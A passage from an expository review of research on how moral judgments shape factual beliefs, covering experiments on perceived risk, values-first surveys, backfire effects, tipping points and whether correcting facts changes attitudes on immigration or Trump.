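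One result about fathers is harder to explain by precautions. When Thomas and colleagues replaced the mothers with fathers, participants treated an absence for work much like an accident, but did not do so for mothers. For precautions to explain this, people would have to believe that fathers who leave a child alone to go to work prepare more carefully than mothers who do. They might instead think that work is more of an obligation for men, as Stanford suggested to GBH. Thomas called the difference small and wanted to replicate it before relying much on it.

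O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues (2023) noticed that in July 2020 the Texas Medical Association ranked a trip to the beach as riskier than sitting in a doctor's waiting room, although researchers had found outdoor spaces safer. In *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure*, they used situations that leave less room for precautions. In one, Joe is stuck in a lift for 25 minutes with five strangers. Depending on the version, he was on his way to reset an elderly neighbour's circuit breaker during dangerous heat, to buy cocaine, or to run a morally neutral errand.

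The 841 American participants rated the risk of infection slightly higher when the person's reason was bad than when it was good, by about 0.11 standard deviations. They did not rate the risk reliably lower for good reasons than for neutral ones. In a second set of stories, participants rated the risk slightly higher for people who had exposed themselves on purpose than for people who had done so by accident. In one of these stories, a woman spends two minutes in a room with 12 friends, either because she chose to drop in on a party or because her roommate had planned the party without telling her.

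These results allow a rough comparison between experimental and correlational estimates of b. Changing the reason from good to bad increased moral condemnation by 1.16 standard deviations and perceived risk by 0.11, so b would be about 0.09. When O'Connor and colleagues instead used participants' own moral ratings to predict their risk ratings, the slope was 0.17. Under the model, the correlational slope would be larger if perceived risk also made people condemn the outing more. However, the second analysis adjusted for how important participants thought the outing was, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

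Even a lift scenario doesn't rule out inference altogether. O'Connor and colleagues point out that readers might imagine a cocaine user living in a different sort of neighbourhood, where neighbours are more likely to be infected. They add that this would be very hard to distinguish from moral influence, because people whose disapproval had raised their risk estimate would probably come up with similar assumptions to justify it. Asking participants to explain their estimates would therefore not show which had happened, and telling them the infection rate in Joe's building would help more.

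Stanford thinks that moral judgments and perceived danger have reinforced each other in American attitudes to parenting. On this account, something, probably news coverage of rare abductions, first made people overestimate the danger to children left alone, and a norm against leaving them alone emerged. Outrage at parents who broke the norm then raised estimates of the danger, which increased the outrage, and so on. In the model, this loop eventually multiplies an initial rise in f0 by 1 / (1 − ab), so both influences would have to be strong for the loop to have a large effect. The factor is only 1.14 when a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, but more than 5 when both are 0.9. Experiments that vary a parent's reason for leaving a child alone provide evidence about b but not a, so they can't show that the loop is strong enough to have changed a whole country's attitudes.

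### Stating values before beliefs

In *Motivated political reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2025) tested whether thinking about a moral view is enough to change a related factual belief, without trying to change the moral view itself. In January 2020 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans about migration, eating animals, gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage. For each topic they wrote one moral statement and one factual statement. For example, the moral statement about animals was that eating them is wrong, and the factual statement was that animals feel less pain than humans.

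One group of 385 people rated how much they agreed with the six moral statements, then how likely the six factual statements were to be true. Another group of 375 rated only the factual statements. Overall, the two groups' factual beliefs did not differ significantly (p = 0.09). Barron and colleagues had also predicted that stating values would spread beliefs out more on topics where people's values differed more, but found no sign of this.

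But the gap between left and right widened. The table gives average beliefs on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers mean beliefs that support the moral position more common on the left.

| Political position | Stated beliefs only | Stated values first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the sample's average | 3.59 | 3.67 | +0.08 |
| Right of the sample's average | 3.33 | 3.20 | −0.12 |
| Gap | 0.27 | 0.47 | +0.20 |

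The two sides moved in opposite directions, so the overall distribution hardly changed. The extra gap is about three quarters as large as the original one, but at a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, it is small in absolute terms. Barron and colleagues preregistered the prediction about left and right, but not the regression they used to test it. They found similar results when they compared Democrats with Republicans, or Clinton voters with Trump voters. The survey company had collected party and voting data separately, so the experiment could not have influenced those answers.

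Barron and colleagues interpreted this result more cautiously in the published article than in their working paper. In the working paper, *Motivated political reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2021) wrote that "values exert an influence on beliefs", contrary to what orthodox Bayesian models predict, and called the effect "quite large". The published abstract says that "thinking about values affects the beliefs people hold" and omits the contrast with Bayesian models. The article also notes that people who stated only their beliefs may already have distorted them to fit their values, so the experiment measures only the additional effect of thinking about those values. Its conclusion still describes the effects as substantial.

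The later wording is better because both groups presumably held the same values. In the model, the experiment didn't change m0 and perhaps raised b for a few minutes. It could have had this effect even if participants had no wish to reach a particular conclusion. Someone who has just agreed that it is wrong to eat animals may remember a documentary about slaughterhouses, and if they judge animals' pain by what comes to mind, they will then rate it higher. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate biased recall from a direct desire for the facts to support one's moral view.

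### Values or party loyalty

A question about whether abortion should be legal reminds people of politics as well as morality. Barron and colleagues chose topics on which Americans disagree, and they accept that drawing attention to the values may also have drawn attention to the political dispute. People may then have answered as they thought a good Democrat or Republican should. Barron and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which people shift their beliefs towards those of their own political camp. If they are right, the experiment shows that group loyalty affects factual beliefs, and moral judgment may matter only because it reminds people which group they belong to.

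Researchers could separate the two explanations by studying people whose values differ from their party's. For example, a Republican might think that abortion should be legal. If stating this view makes her doubt that abortion causes much distress, her belief has moved towards her own moral judgment. If it makes her more inclined to think that abortion causes distress, her belief has moved towards her party's position. Barron and colleagues could not make this comparison properly because they never asked the second group about its values. A new study could ask all participants about their values a month beforehand, then remind only half of them of their answers just before the factual questions.

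Party loyalty is less of a problem for the essay experiment. If the topic of capital punishment had only reminded readers of their parties, the beliefs of Democrats and Republicans would have moved apart whichever essay they read. Party loyalty doesn't explain why the beliefs of the two essays' readers moved in opposite directions. It is also less of a problem for the story about Joe, since neither party has a position on lifts.

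### Answers that people do not believe

Expressive responding means answering a question to show approval or disapproval, regardless of what one believes. To include this in the model, suppose a person's answer to the factual question is f + e·m, where e is how much the moral view affects the answer without affecting the belief. An experiment that raises m by one unit then changes the answer by b + e. If b + e is 0.6, the effect could be entirely a change in belief, entirely expressive responding, or a mix of the two.

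Paying people for correct answers should reduce exaggeration, but it may also reduce the moral view's real effect on what they believe, because people who are paid may reason better. If payment cuts the measured effect of the moral view from 0.6 to 0.2, the 0.4 drop could be exaggeration or a real distortion that payment corrected. An effect that remains when the payment is sizable is more informative, because it is unlikely to be only exaggeration.

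Paying participants for accuracy also requires a known correct answer, and no one knows how many innocent people the United States has executed, or exactly how dangerous it is for an 8-year-old to read in a coffee shop. Barron and colleagues chose factual statements on which scientists have no clear consensus, because people are more likely to believe what they want when they don't expect to be proved wrong. They did not pay for accuracy, partly because earlier research suggested that payment doesn't necessarily make people more truthful in surveys like theirs. They concede that some participants may have reported beliefs they didn't hold. Even when there is an official answer, participants who distrust the researchers may give the answer they expect to be marked correct instead of the one they believe.

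Two other groups in the same study provide some indirect evidence. Barron and colleagues told 363 people that another participant would see their answers before deciding whether to give money to related charities. People who like to make a point should have exaggerated more, but the gap between left and right was almost the same as among those who stated their values without an audience. Another 377 people knew while answering that they would soon have to divide $3 between themselves and each charity, with one of the six decisions actually carried out. Doubting the facts that supported a charity's cause would have made it easier to keep the money, but on average they did not do this. Both results suggest that people don't change their answers for just any reason. However, participants who want to look consistent to the researchers have the same reason to do so whether or not another participant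 will see their answers.

### The Bayesian critique

Two people who start with different beliefs about deterrence can rationally disagree about whether to trust the same study, so their disagreement doesn't prove motivated reasoning. To show that a wish has distorted someone's thinking, researchers have to show that the person's conclusion differs from what their earlier beliefs and the new information together justify.

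Random assignment removes part of this problem. In Liu and Ditto's experiment, people who read different essays should have started with similar beliefs on average, so different starting points can't explain why their beliefs diverged. But a Bayesian may still learn something from an essay, or from a mother's reason for leaving. Barron and colleagues avoided this by supplying no new information. Even so, people with imperfect memories may recall different parts of what they know after different questions, and so end up with different beliefs without wanting any of them to be true.

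Barron and colleagues describe an experiment in which the economist Michael Thaler (2024) supplied news that should not change a Bayesian's trust in its source. For example, a woman might guess last year's murder rate, choosing a number so that she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower. A computer then tosses a coin to pick between a source that always tells the truth and one that always lies. The chosen source tells her that the true figure is higher than her guess.

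The truthful source would give this message if the figure was higher, and the lying source would give it if the figure was lower. By her own estimate, these were equally likely, so the message is no evidence about which source she has, and she should still think it 50% likely that the source is truthful. If she thinks it 65% likely when the message pleases her and 35% likely when it doesn't, her earlier beliefs can't justify the difference. Thaler found that people do trust news more when it agrees with their party's views. That is good evidence of motivated reasoning, but it doesn't separate the effect of moral judgment from that of party loyalty.

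### A decisive experiment

The most convincing test would combine Thaler's method with Liu and Ditto's essays. Participants would read one of the two essays on the morality of capital punishment, chosen at random. They would then guess a figure that researchers can check, such as how much the murder rate differed last year between states with the death penalty and states without it. They would again choose a number that they think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. Participants would then receive a message from either the truthful or the lying source and say how likely the source was to be truthful. The researchers would pay them for accuracy.

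Suppose that people who had read the essay against executions trusted messages that made the death penalty look useless more than people who had read the other essay did. Hidden facts in the essays could not easily explain this. If an essay had led a reader to expect less deterrence, the reader's guess would already reflect that. Party loyalty could not explain it either, since both essays would have readers from both parties. The computer would record which source had sent the message, so the researchers could pay for correct answers even though nobody knows for certain whether executions deter murder.

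Exaggerated guesses would, if anything, hide the effect. A reader who overstated the murder rate in death-penalty states to make a point would privately expect the true figure to be lower. That reader should distrust a message that the figure is higher than the guess, even though it is the more welcome message. The researchers would still need to check that participants understood what a midpoint is, because a careless guess would make the message informative.

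To test whether the disapproval has to be moral, researchers could add a third essay that makes people dislike executions without calling them wrong, for example by describing in detail how unpleasant they are to watch. They should also ask participants about the murder figures again some weeks later. If the difference between the groups had disappeared by then, the experiment would show that a moral judgment can briefly distort a factual belief, but most people have held their views on the death penalty for years.

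## When contrary evidence changes a motivated belief

Most people who have held a view on the death penalty for decades have seen some evidence against the factual beliefs that go with it. Psychologists disagree about whether people who see more of this evidence revise their beliefs a little with each new fact, hold out until the evidence is overwhelming, or become more convinced that they were right.

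### Unequal standards of proof

A moral view can protect a factual belief even in someone who looks at all the evidence. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich suggested that when people want to believe a claim, they ask themselves "Can I believe this?" and are satisfied with any decent evidence for it. When they don't want to believe it, they ask "Must I believe this?" and look for a reason to say no. They can usually find one, since almost every study has some weakness.

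Suppose a woman who condemns executions starts with no idea whether they deter murder, and each study she reads doubles the odds of the result it reports. She should be 67% confident of a result after one study, and 97% confident after five studies that agree. If she accepts welcome conclusions at 60% confidence and unwelcome ones only at 95%, then even if her probabilities are correct the whole time, she will need one study to accept that executions don't deter murder and five to accept that they do.

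It is often sensible to demand more proof for some claims than for others, because some mistakes do more damage. A hospital should want stronger evidence that a drug is safe than that its new office curtains are fireproof. But someone who keeps rejecting a claim as unproven may start to treat it as false, and the high standard then leads to a factual mistake.

In *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015) tested whether people judge research more harshly when its conclusion offends them. They had 101 people read six short reports of invented studies. Three reports supported offensive hypotheses, such as the claim that men are more successful than women because they are more motivated and have greater cognitive capacities. The other three supported neutral ones, such as the claim that eating breakfast every day helps people keep a healthy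 weight. Participants rated the offensive reports lower on all five questions. For example, when asked whether the study was well conducted, they gave the offensive reports an average of 3.36 out of 5 and the neutral ones 3.76. The differences were small, between 0.22 and 0.38 standard deviations.

People may also have doubted the offensive hypotheses more to begin with. Colombo and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing hypotheses that 40 Dutch students had found about equally credible, but the claim about breakfast scored 3.85 out of 5 for credibility, while the other five scored between 1.30 and 2.05. The breakfast claim raised the average for the neutral hypotheses to 2.4, compared with 1.65 for the offensive ones. Without it, both sets averaged about 1.7, so an analysis that left it out would be a fairer test.

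In a second study, Colombo and colleagues promised some of the 141 students extra money if their ratings matched those of an expert panel, which did not exist. This time, plausibility was the only rating that was clearly lower for the offensive reports. The money did not reduce this difference, but students trying to match the experts may have assumed that the experts would dislike the offensive reports too.

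### Moral reasons for believing

Kunda thought people who reason towards a preferred conclusion still need to see themselves as objective. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that many people drop this requirement when their reasons are moral. Across two surveys, they asked a total of 347 participants about claims such as "God exists" and "people have free will". Participants reported whether they believed each claim, which way their evidence pointed, and whether believing it would make them a better or more helpful person.

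When participants thought their evidence did not favour a claim, they believed it only 17% of the time. This rose to 43% for the fifth of beliefs in which they saw the most moral value, and they generally felt justified in holding these beliefs. They did not give themselves the same leeway for beliefs that merely made life easier or more pleasant. The surveys do not show whether the belief or its perceived value came first, since people who already believe in God may for that reason think that the belief does them good.

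Cusimano and Lombrozo then ran experiments using two real studies of restaurant customers in Houston. The studies used very similar methods, but one found that white customers left larger tips than others, while the second found no difference. Among 700 participants, 70% of those who read the study that found no difference accepted its result, compared with 53% of those who read the study that found one. Prior beliefs don't easily explain this, because participants had guessed beforehand, on average, that Black customers tipped slightly less. Some participants may have suspected that the researchers who reported a difference were prejudiced, although the descriptions gave them no particular reason to.

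In another version, with 1,070 participants, those who had read about a racial difference were more likely to admit that their own views about respect had influenced their evaluation (4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.4 among those who had read that there was none). Across the whole experiment, 74% thought these views had influenced them by the right amount.

The last experiment measured the standard of proof more directly. Cusimano and Lombrozo asked 800 people which mistake worried them more: wrongly concluding that puberty blockers help teenagers with gender dysphoria, or wrongly concluding that they don't. Each participant then read one of two results from a Dutch study of adolescents who took the drugs, either that their psychological functioning had improved or that their dysphoria had not. People who mainly feared that teenagers would get treatment and regret it were less likely to accept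 the first result and more likely to accept the second, even after the researchers adjusted for what participants had expected. People with the opposite fear did the reverse. About three quarters in each case said they had given these fears the right weight.

People also accept that others may let moral concerns influence their beliefs. In Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020), *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, participants read stories, including one about Adam, whose childhood friend is under investigation after police found cocaine in his room. Participants demanded less evidence for morally beneficial beliefs than for morally risky ones, and sometimes thought a person ought to hold a belief that the evidence did not support.

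If people approve of their own bias, pointing it out may achieve little. Arguing that the unwelcome belief is less dangerous than they fear might work better. However, these participants had moral views about holding the belief itself, such as that it is disrespectful to believe certain things about a racial group. Someone who thinks executions are wrong may not think it is wrong to believe that executions deter murder, and may be much less willing to admit that morality influenced their answer about deterrence.

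### A simulated primary campaign

Enough contrary evidence can meet even a very high standard of proof. In *The Affective Tipping Point*, the political scientists Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010) looked for the point at which this happens in voters' opinions of candidates. They expected voters to defend a favourite against a little bad news, and perhaps even to like the candidate more, but to begin revising their opinion once the bad news reached a certain amount, called the tipping point.

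Redlawsk and colleagues recruited 207 adults in eastern Iowa and analysed the results of 189. Each participant spent 25 minutes at a computer following a primary campaign between four invented candidates from the participant's party. Headlines appeared and disappeared, and participants clicked on the ones they wanted to read. After about seven minutes, they chose a favourite and rated every candidate from 0 to 100.

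The computer then randomly assigned them to five groups. For four of the groups, it altered 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the available information so that it clashed with the participant's preferences. A supporter of abortion rights, for example, might learn that their favourite candidate opposed abortion. The fifth group saw unaltered information. Participants rated the candidates twice more during the campaign and again after voting.

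By the end, the 40% and 80% groups thought less of their original favourite. The other three groups did not, and the differences between those three were not statistically significant. Redlawsk and colleagues fitted a curve relating the change in rating to the share of unwelcome information in what participants had actually read. The curve rises to a peak at 13.4% unwelcome information and falls back to its starting level at about 28%. Based on the published coefficients, the rating at the peak is about 7.5 points higher than for a candidate with whom the voter never disagreed.

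The figure of 13.4% is much less certain than it looks. Redlawsk and colleagues give no confidence interval for it, and the term that makes the curve rise at first is not significant at the usual level (p = 0.092). Lowering that term's coefficient by one standard error, with the others unchanged, moves the peak to about 5%, and raising it by the same amount moves the peak to about 29%. This is only a rough guide, because the coefficients would normally change together. There are also few data on the rising part of the curve. Hardly anyone agrees with a politician about everything, so even the group with unaltered information found an average of 15.5% of it unwelcome, and only 18 participants read nothing unwelcome.

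These 18 people matter because a voter's rating of a candidate can rise for rational reasons. A voter who disagrees with 13% of what she reads about a candidate may agree with most of the rest, and can sensibly like the candidate more as a result. To show that bad news itself raised support, researchers need to compare voters like her with voters who read no bad news.

Redlawsk and colleagues found other signs that participants were defending their favourites. Participants took about 0.6 seconds longer to read an unwelcome item than a welcome one of the same length. Those who had read a small amount of unwelcome information later recalled more good things about their favourite than any other group did, perhaps because they had answered each piece of bad news by reminding themselves why they liked the candidate.

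### Anxiety

Redlawsk and colleagues suspected that anxiety ends this defence. According to the theory of affective intelligence, people normally process political information habitually, but a threatening surprise makes them anxious, and anxious people pay closer attention. A little bad news would not make them anxious enough to do this.

Participants rated how strongly ten words such as "nervous" and "upset" described them before and after the campaign. Negative feelings did not change in the group that had encountered the least unwelcome information. They increased with the amount of unwelcome information, but were lower again in the group that had encountered the most. Fewer than 20% of that last group still voted for their original favourite, so they may have had less to be anxious about.

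The pattern fits the theory, but Redlawsk and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish cause. They measured these feelings only before and after the campaign, so they can't tell whether participants became anxious before they changed their minds or as a result. They had also tried to make half the participants anxious at the start by telling them that the project's funding depended on how well they did. That could have been a more direct test, but the instructions did not have the intended effect.

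Participants in this research had known the candidates for only seven minutes when they picked a favourite. Nobody had campaigned for these candidates, had relatives who supported them, or thought it immoral to vote for anyone else. Redlawsk and colleagues expect real voters with long-standing loyalties to need much more bad news before changing their minds. Ratings of candidates are also not factual beliefs, since two voters can know the same facts about a politician and give ratings of 20 and 80 without either being mistaken.

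### Telling a threshold from gradual change

A belief can seem to have a tipping point even when it is changing exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose Maya, Tom and Ruth all believe that executions deter murder, and each reads 12 independent studies that find no deterrent effect. Each study should halve the odds that executions deter. Maya starts 90% confident and halves her odds after every study. Tom does the same but starts 99.9% confident. Ruth starts at 90% but defends her belief. After each of the first four studies, she thinks of so many counterarguments that her odds rise by a quarter. She halves her odds after each of the remaining eight.

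| Studies read | Maya | Tom | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 2 | 69% | 99.6% | 93% |
| 4 | 36% | 98% | 96% |
| 6 | 12% | 94% | 85% |
| 8 | 3% | 80% | 58% |
| 10 | 1% | 49% | 26% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 20% | 8% |

Tom treats every study alike, even though his confidence hardly seems to change over the first six and then collapses. Only Ruth has a tipping point, and the clearest sign of it is that her confidence rises at first. If she had merely ignored the first four studies, researchers could still distinguish her from Tom by converting the percentages to odds, since his odds halve with each study from the beginning and hers would stay at 9 to 1 until the fifth. They can't convert a rating of how much someone likes a candidate to odds.

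Yes-or-no questions make gradual changes in belief look sudden. Suppose Maya says "yes" whenever she is more than 50% confident. After three studies, she will say that executions deter murder, and after a fourth she will say that they don't, although her confidence has fallen steadily. The woman who accepts unwelcome claims only when she is 95% confident in them will also seem to change her mind suddenly.

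A group's average confidence can decline smoothly even if every member has a sharp tipping point, because members may reach it after different amounts of evidence. A group can also have a threshold that none of its members has. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022) combines an experiment on energy technologies with a mathematical model of people exchanging arguments. In the experiment, people found arguments for their own side more persuasive. In the model, opinions become more moderate when this bias is weak, but the group splits into opposing camps once the bias passes a certain strength.

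### Does contrary evidence backfire?

Ruth's reaction to the first four studies is an example of backfire, in which evidence against a belief strengthens it. *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) traces the research on such reactions to a 1979 experiment on capital punishment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Students read two reports, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Both supporters and opponents of the death penalty found the report on their own side more convincing and said they had become surer of their view. But later researchers who measured people's opinions before and after, instead of asking them how much they had changed, did not find that the two camps had moved apart.

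Nyhan and Reifler introduced the term "backfire effect" in 2010, after corrections about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq seemed to strengthen some conservatives' false beliefs. Velez and Liu describe several attempts to replicate the effect. Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,000 people. They found no backfire effect, and the corrections generally made beliefs more accurate. Guess and Coppock (2020) found no backlash in three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, even though they ran one of the experiments on guns days after a mass shooting in Orlando.

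These results make it unlikely that contrary evidence usually strengthens people's beliefs, but they don't show that people give it the weight it deserves. Someone whose confidence should drop from 90% to 69% after two studies, but drops only to 85%, may still be protecting a moral view even though they moved in the right direction. As in the Bayesian case, it is hard to tell such resistance from reasonable doubt about the source.

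Backfire sometimes occurs outside surveys. In *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading*, Yang, Qureshi and Zaman (2020) ran automated Twitter accounts that posted in favour of immigration to users who opposed it. When an account also made contact with these users, they later used extreme anti-immigration language more often than a control group did. They may have become more hostile to immigrants, or just annoyed and more outspoken. Either way, their language doesn't show whether their factual beliefs had changed.

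### Arguments about what people care about most

Supporters of the older theory could reply that people who don't care much about an issue, such as the minimum wage, have little reason to defend their beliefs about it. In the essay *The Fairest Test*, Velez describes training among the psychologists who developed that theory, and later wanting to give it the most generous test possible. That meant finding out what each participant cared about and then arguing against it, which was impractical until language models could write the arguments.

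Velez and Liu asked participants to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position, then used the model GPT-3 to turn each answer into a survey question and write arguments about it. In the first two experiments, participants read four short arguments that supported their position, opposed it, or were evenly mixed. Participants in the first experiment began with an average certainty of 97 out of 100. In that experiment, people who read only opposing arguments disparaged them in 25% of responses, compared with 9% among people who read only supporting arguments, and spent longer on them. But most measures of their opinions showed no change, and where opinions did move, people became slightly less certain. So people can hold unwelcome arguments to a stricter standard without becoming more extreme.

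In the next three experiments, Velez and Liu compared a full paragraph of argument with an unrelated text. Some paragraphs were passionate but civil. Others attacked the participant's position with contempt. One shown to supporters of free college included the line "It is time to stop expecting handouts". Because many participants had already chosen the highest possible answers on the older scales, the last two experiments used new ones, which measured how far people would go to defend their position in public and what they would sacrifice for it.

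| Experiment | Tone | Measure | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Civil | Agreement with own position (1 to 7) | −0.51 |
| 3 | Civil | Certainty (1 to 9) | No clear effect |
| 4 | Hostile | Willingness to defend it | +0.19 |
| 4 | Hostile | Willingness to bear costs | +0.18 |
| 5 | Civil | Willingness to defend it | −0.22 |
| 5 | Civil | Willingness to bear costs | No clear effect (+0.09) |
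| 5 | Hostile | Willingness to defend it | No clear effect (−0.02) |
| 5 | Hostile | Willingness to bear costs | +0.20 |

Civil arguments therefore weakened people's positions or left them about the same, while hostile ones hardened them on three of the four measures. Velez and Liu conclude that attitudes can harden when people face vitriolic attacks on something they care about, but rarely do otherwise. The evidence that tone makes the difference is a little weaker than it appears in the table. In the fifth experiment, hostile arguments raised willingness to bear costs by only 0.11 points more than civil ones did, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.07. An insult may also make people more willing to fight for a position without making them any surer that it is right.

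Other researchers have since found that AI-written arguments can change opinions. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of message against people's existing views, and all four shifted attitudes. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) reports two trials, with 811 and 838 Americans, in which chatbots reduced polarisation and the effects persisted after a month. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who defended their own side against an AI moved towards the AI's position on the topic they discussed, but not on three other issues.

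### Moralised factual beliefs

None of these studies has established a tipping point for a factual belief that rests on a moral view. Redlawsk and colleagues varied the amount of contrary information, but they studied opinions of candidates. Velez and Liu studied deeply held convictions, but they measured policy positions and did not gradually increase the amount of evidence. Wood and Porter did measure factual beliefs, and their results fit gradual revision better than an initial strengthening of the belief. However, a study that gives each person one correction can't show how repeated corrections would affect the belief.

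A direct test for a tipping point would start with people who hold strong moral views on the death penalty. Researchers would show them a randomly chosen number of real findings, from zero to twelve, against their factual beliefs, and ask after each one how probable they think those beliefs are. If people's odds barely moved, or rose, over the first few findings and then began to fall steadily, that would be good evidence of a tipping point. The researchers would have to make the findings about equally strong and vary their order, so that one very persuasive study could not explain a sudden change.

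Outside a laboratory, many people might never read enough contrary evidence to reach a tipping point. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025), a review of research on strongly held moral beliefs, describes people as unwilling to seek out corrective information once they have moralised an issue. Redlawsk's participants could not easily avoid bad news, because they could not tell from a headline whether the item behind it would be welcome. Newspaper readers usually can, so they can skip the stories they would rather not read.

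## Whether correcting facts changes moral views

When someone reads an unwelcome news story and believes it, they correct a factual belief. The claim that correcting facts changes moral views also requires a change in the moral view that went with the old belief.

### Why philosophers expect corrections to work

Some of the claim's best-known defenders are moral realists, philosophers who think that certain moral statements are true regardless of what anyone believes. Disagreement is awkward for realists, because if there are moral truths, one would expect people to have agreed on more of them by now. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd replied that nearly all everyday moral disputes would disappear if people agreed on the nonmoral facts. David Brink made a similar argument in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), but acknowledged that nonmoral facts can be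 hard to establish. For example, two people who both want to help the poor may argue about the minimum wage all their lives because they disagree about how it affects jobs.

Boyd and Brink had in mind people who agree on all the relevant facts, so neither is committed to expecting that information about deterrence alone will change anyone's moral views. Writers on moral progress apply the idea to history. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), stress that people often exclude other groups from moral concern because of false beliefs about them, for example that they are dangerous or naturally inferior. They also count it as progress when people stop condemning harmless acts, such as masturbation or lending money at interest. Elizabeth Anderson, in a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, treats emancipation partly as an experiment that tested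 the prediction by slavery's defenders that freed people would not work without compulsion. Michele Moody-Adams argues in *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999) that people make moral progress mainly by better understanding what their existing values require.

Neither Anderson nor Moody-Adams thinks all false beliefs are innocent mistakes. Moody-Adams uses the term "affected ignorance" for refusing to find out what one would rather not know, and Anderson argues that having power biases people's moral views. A defensible version of the claim that correcting facts changes moral views should therefore allow for some resistance. On this version, most people share enough values to reject a cruel practice, false beliefs about its victims or effects keep them from doing so, and most will change their minds once they can no longer avoid the truth.

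### If the moral view came first

The reverse influence of moral judgments on factual beliefs suggests an objection:

1. Many people hold a factual belief because they already held the moral view that it supports.
2. In these people, the moral view has another source, such as an intuition, an upbringing or loyalty to a group.
3. Giving up a belief changes only the views that depend on it.
4. So when these people give up the factual belief, the source of their moral view remains, and they keep the view.
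5. If there are many such people, correcting factual beliefs will change fewer moral views than the factual-correction claim implies.

The experiments described earlier support the first premise, though most of their effects were small. Barron and colleagues also found that values and factual beliefs matched in all six of the policy areas they studied, but a match alone doesn't show which came first.

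The step to the fourth premise is the weakest, because a belief can begin as a justification for a view and later become its main support. For example, a woman might oppose executions because her church does, and come to believe, partly for that reason, that courts often condemn innocent people. She might later leave the church and stop thinking that killing a murderer is wrong in itself. If she then learned that courts almost never condemn innocent people, she might well change her mind about executions, even though her moral view helped produce the belief.

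People can draw three conclusions from the objection. The most extreme is that corrections have no effect on moral views, which would be true only if nobody's moral view depended on the facts. A more modest conclusion is that people overestimate the effect because they assume that the facts explain every match between a moral view and a factual belief. In the two-equation model, the effect estimated from a survey was 0.59, while the true effect was 0.23. The third is that a correction may succeed only after the moral view has weakened for some other reason, in which case the correction would seem to have caused a change that had already begun.

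### Corrected beliefs and unchanged attitudes

Researchers can test these conclusions by correcting a belief and then measuring both the belief and the related attitude. Americans, for example, overestimate how many immigrants live in the United States. John Sides, a political scientist, reports for Good Authority that respondents in one study put the foreign-born share of the population at 28%, when it was 12%. People who give higher estimates also tend to view immigrants less favourably.

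*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments, run over 11 years, that tested whether telling people the true size of the immigrant population changed their attitudes. The experiments usually presented the figure as a news story and asked respondents whether they had heard it, so that they would not feel reprimanded. The correction changed people's factual beliefs but did not consistently change their views on immigration. A 2016 version of the article gives results for four national surveys, using a five-point scale on which higher numbers mean wanting less immigration. Compared with people who had only guessed the figure, those who received it scored 0.24 higher in one survey, 0.29 lower in another, and 0.23 and 0.04 higher in the last two. The correction had no greater effect on the views of people who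 had overestimated the most.

*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2019) tested corrections during the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants read an article about Donald Trump's convention speech, which described rising crime in America. Some versions added FBI figures showing that violent crime had fallen steeply since the early 1990s. In the sample from a polling company, Trump supporters who did not see these figures rated the trend in crime at 4.17 out of 5, where 5 means a large increase. Those who saw them rated it at 3.31. Even when the article also quoted Trump's campaign chairman rejecting the figures, the rating was only 3.62.

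In a second experiment, on the night of a presidential debate, participants read Trump's claim that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Half also read that unemployment had fallen in both states. The table compares the change in belief with the change in attitude.

| Correction | People | Change in belief | Change in attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% of US residents were born abroad | US survey respondents | Estimates fell by 6 or 11 percentage points | No consistent change in views on immigration |
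| Violent crime has fallen | Trump supporters in a polling company's sample | −0.86 on a five-point scale | −0.10 in Trump's favourability (1 to 5) |
| Violent crime has fallen | Trump supporters recruited from an online job site | −0.97 on a five-point scale | −0.21 in Trump's favourability (1 to 5) |
| Unemployment has fallen in Michigan and Ohio | Trump supporters after a debate | −0.54 on a five-point scale | No measurable change in voting intention five days later |

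None of the changes in attitude to Trump was statistically significant. The estimate of −0.21 is uncertain enough that the true change could be a fall of nearly half a point, so the experiment doesn't show that the correction had no effect. But Trump's supporters rated him about 2.4 points higher than Clinton's supporters did, and even a fall of half a point would have left most of that gap. Coppock et al. (2023) cite this study when they call the effects of fact-checks on attitudes to the politicians involved "minuscule at best", but they also list two studies as exceptions. In one, Wintersieck (2017) tested students' reactions to fact-checks that had judged a candidate honest, whereas Nyhan and colleagues tested corrections of misleading claims.

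Trump's supporters seem to have accepted that crime had fallen while distrusting the statistics that showed it. Those who saw the FBI figures moved their beliefs towards them, but rated federal crime statistics as less accurate than did those who read only Trump's claims (2.7 compared with 3.0 out of 4). Nyhan and colleagues also checked whether supporters who accepted the fall in crime explained it in a way that suited their politics, for example by crediting tougher policing, and found no evidence that they did. The simplest explanation is that their support for Trump did not depend on a crime statistic, so correcting one gave them no reason to abandon him.

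### Does the fact matter to the moral view?

These experiments are not quite fair tests of the claim that correcting facts changes moral views, because that claim concerns facts people need to reach their moral conclusions. Hardly anyone believes that immigration is acceptable when 12% of residents are foreign-born but wrong when 28% are. Someone who objects that immigrants take jobs or live on welfare learns nothing relevant from the census figure.

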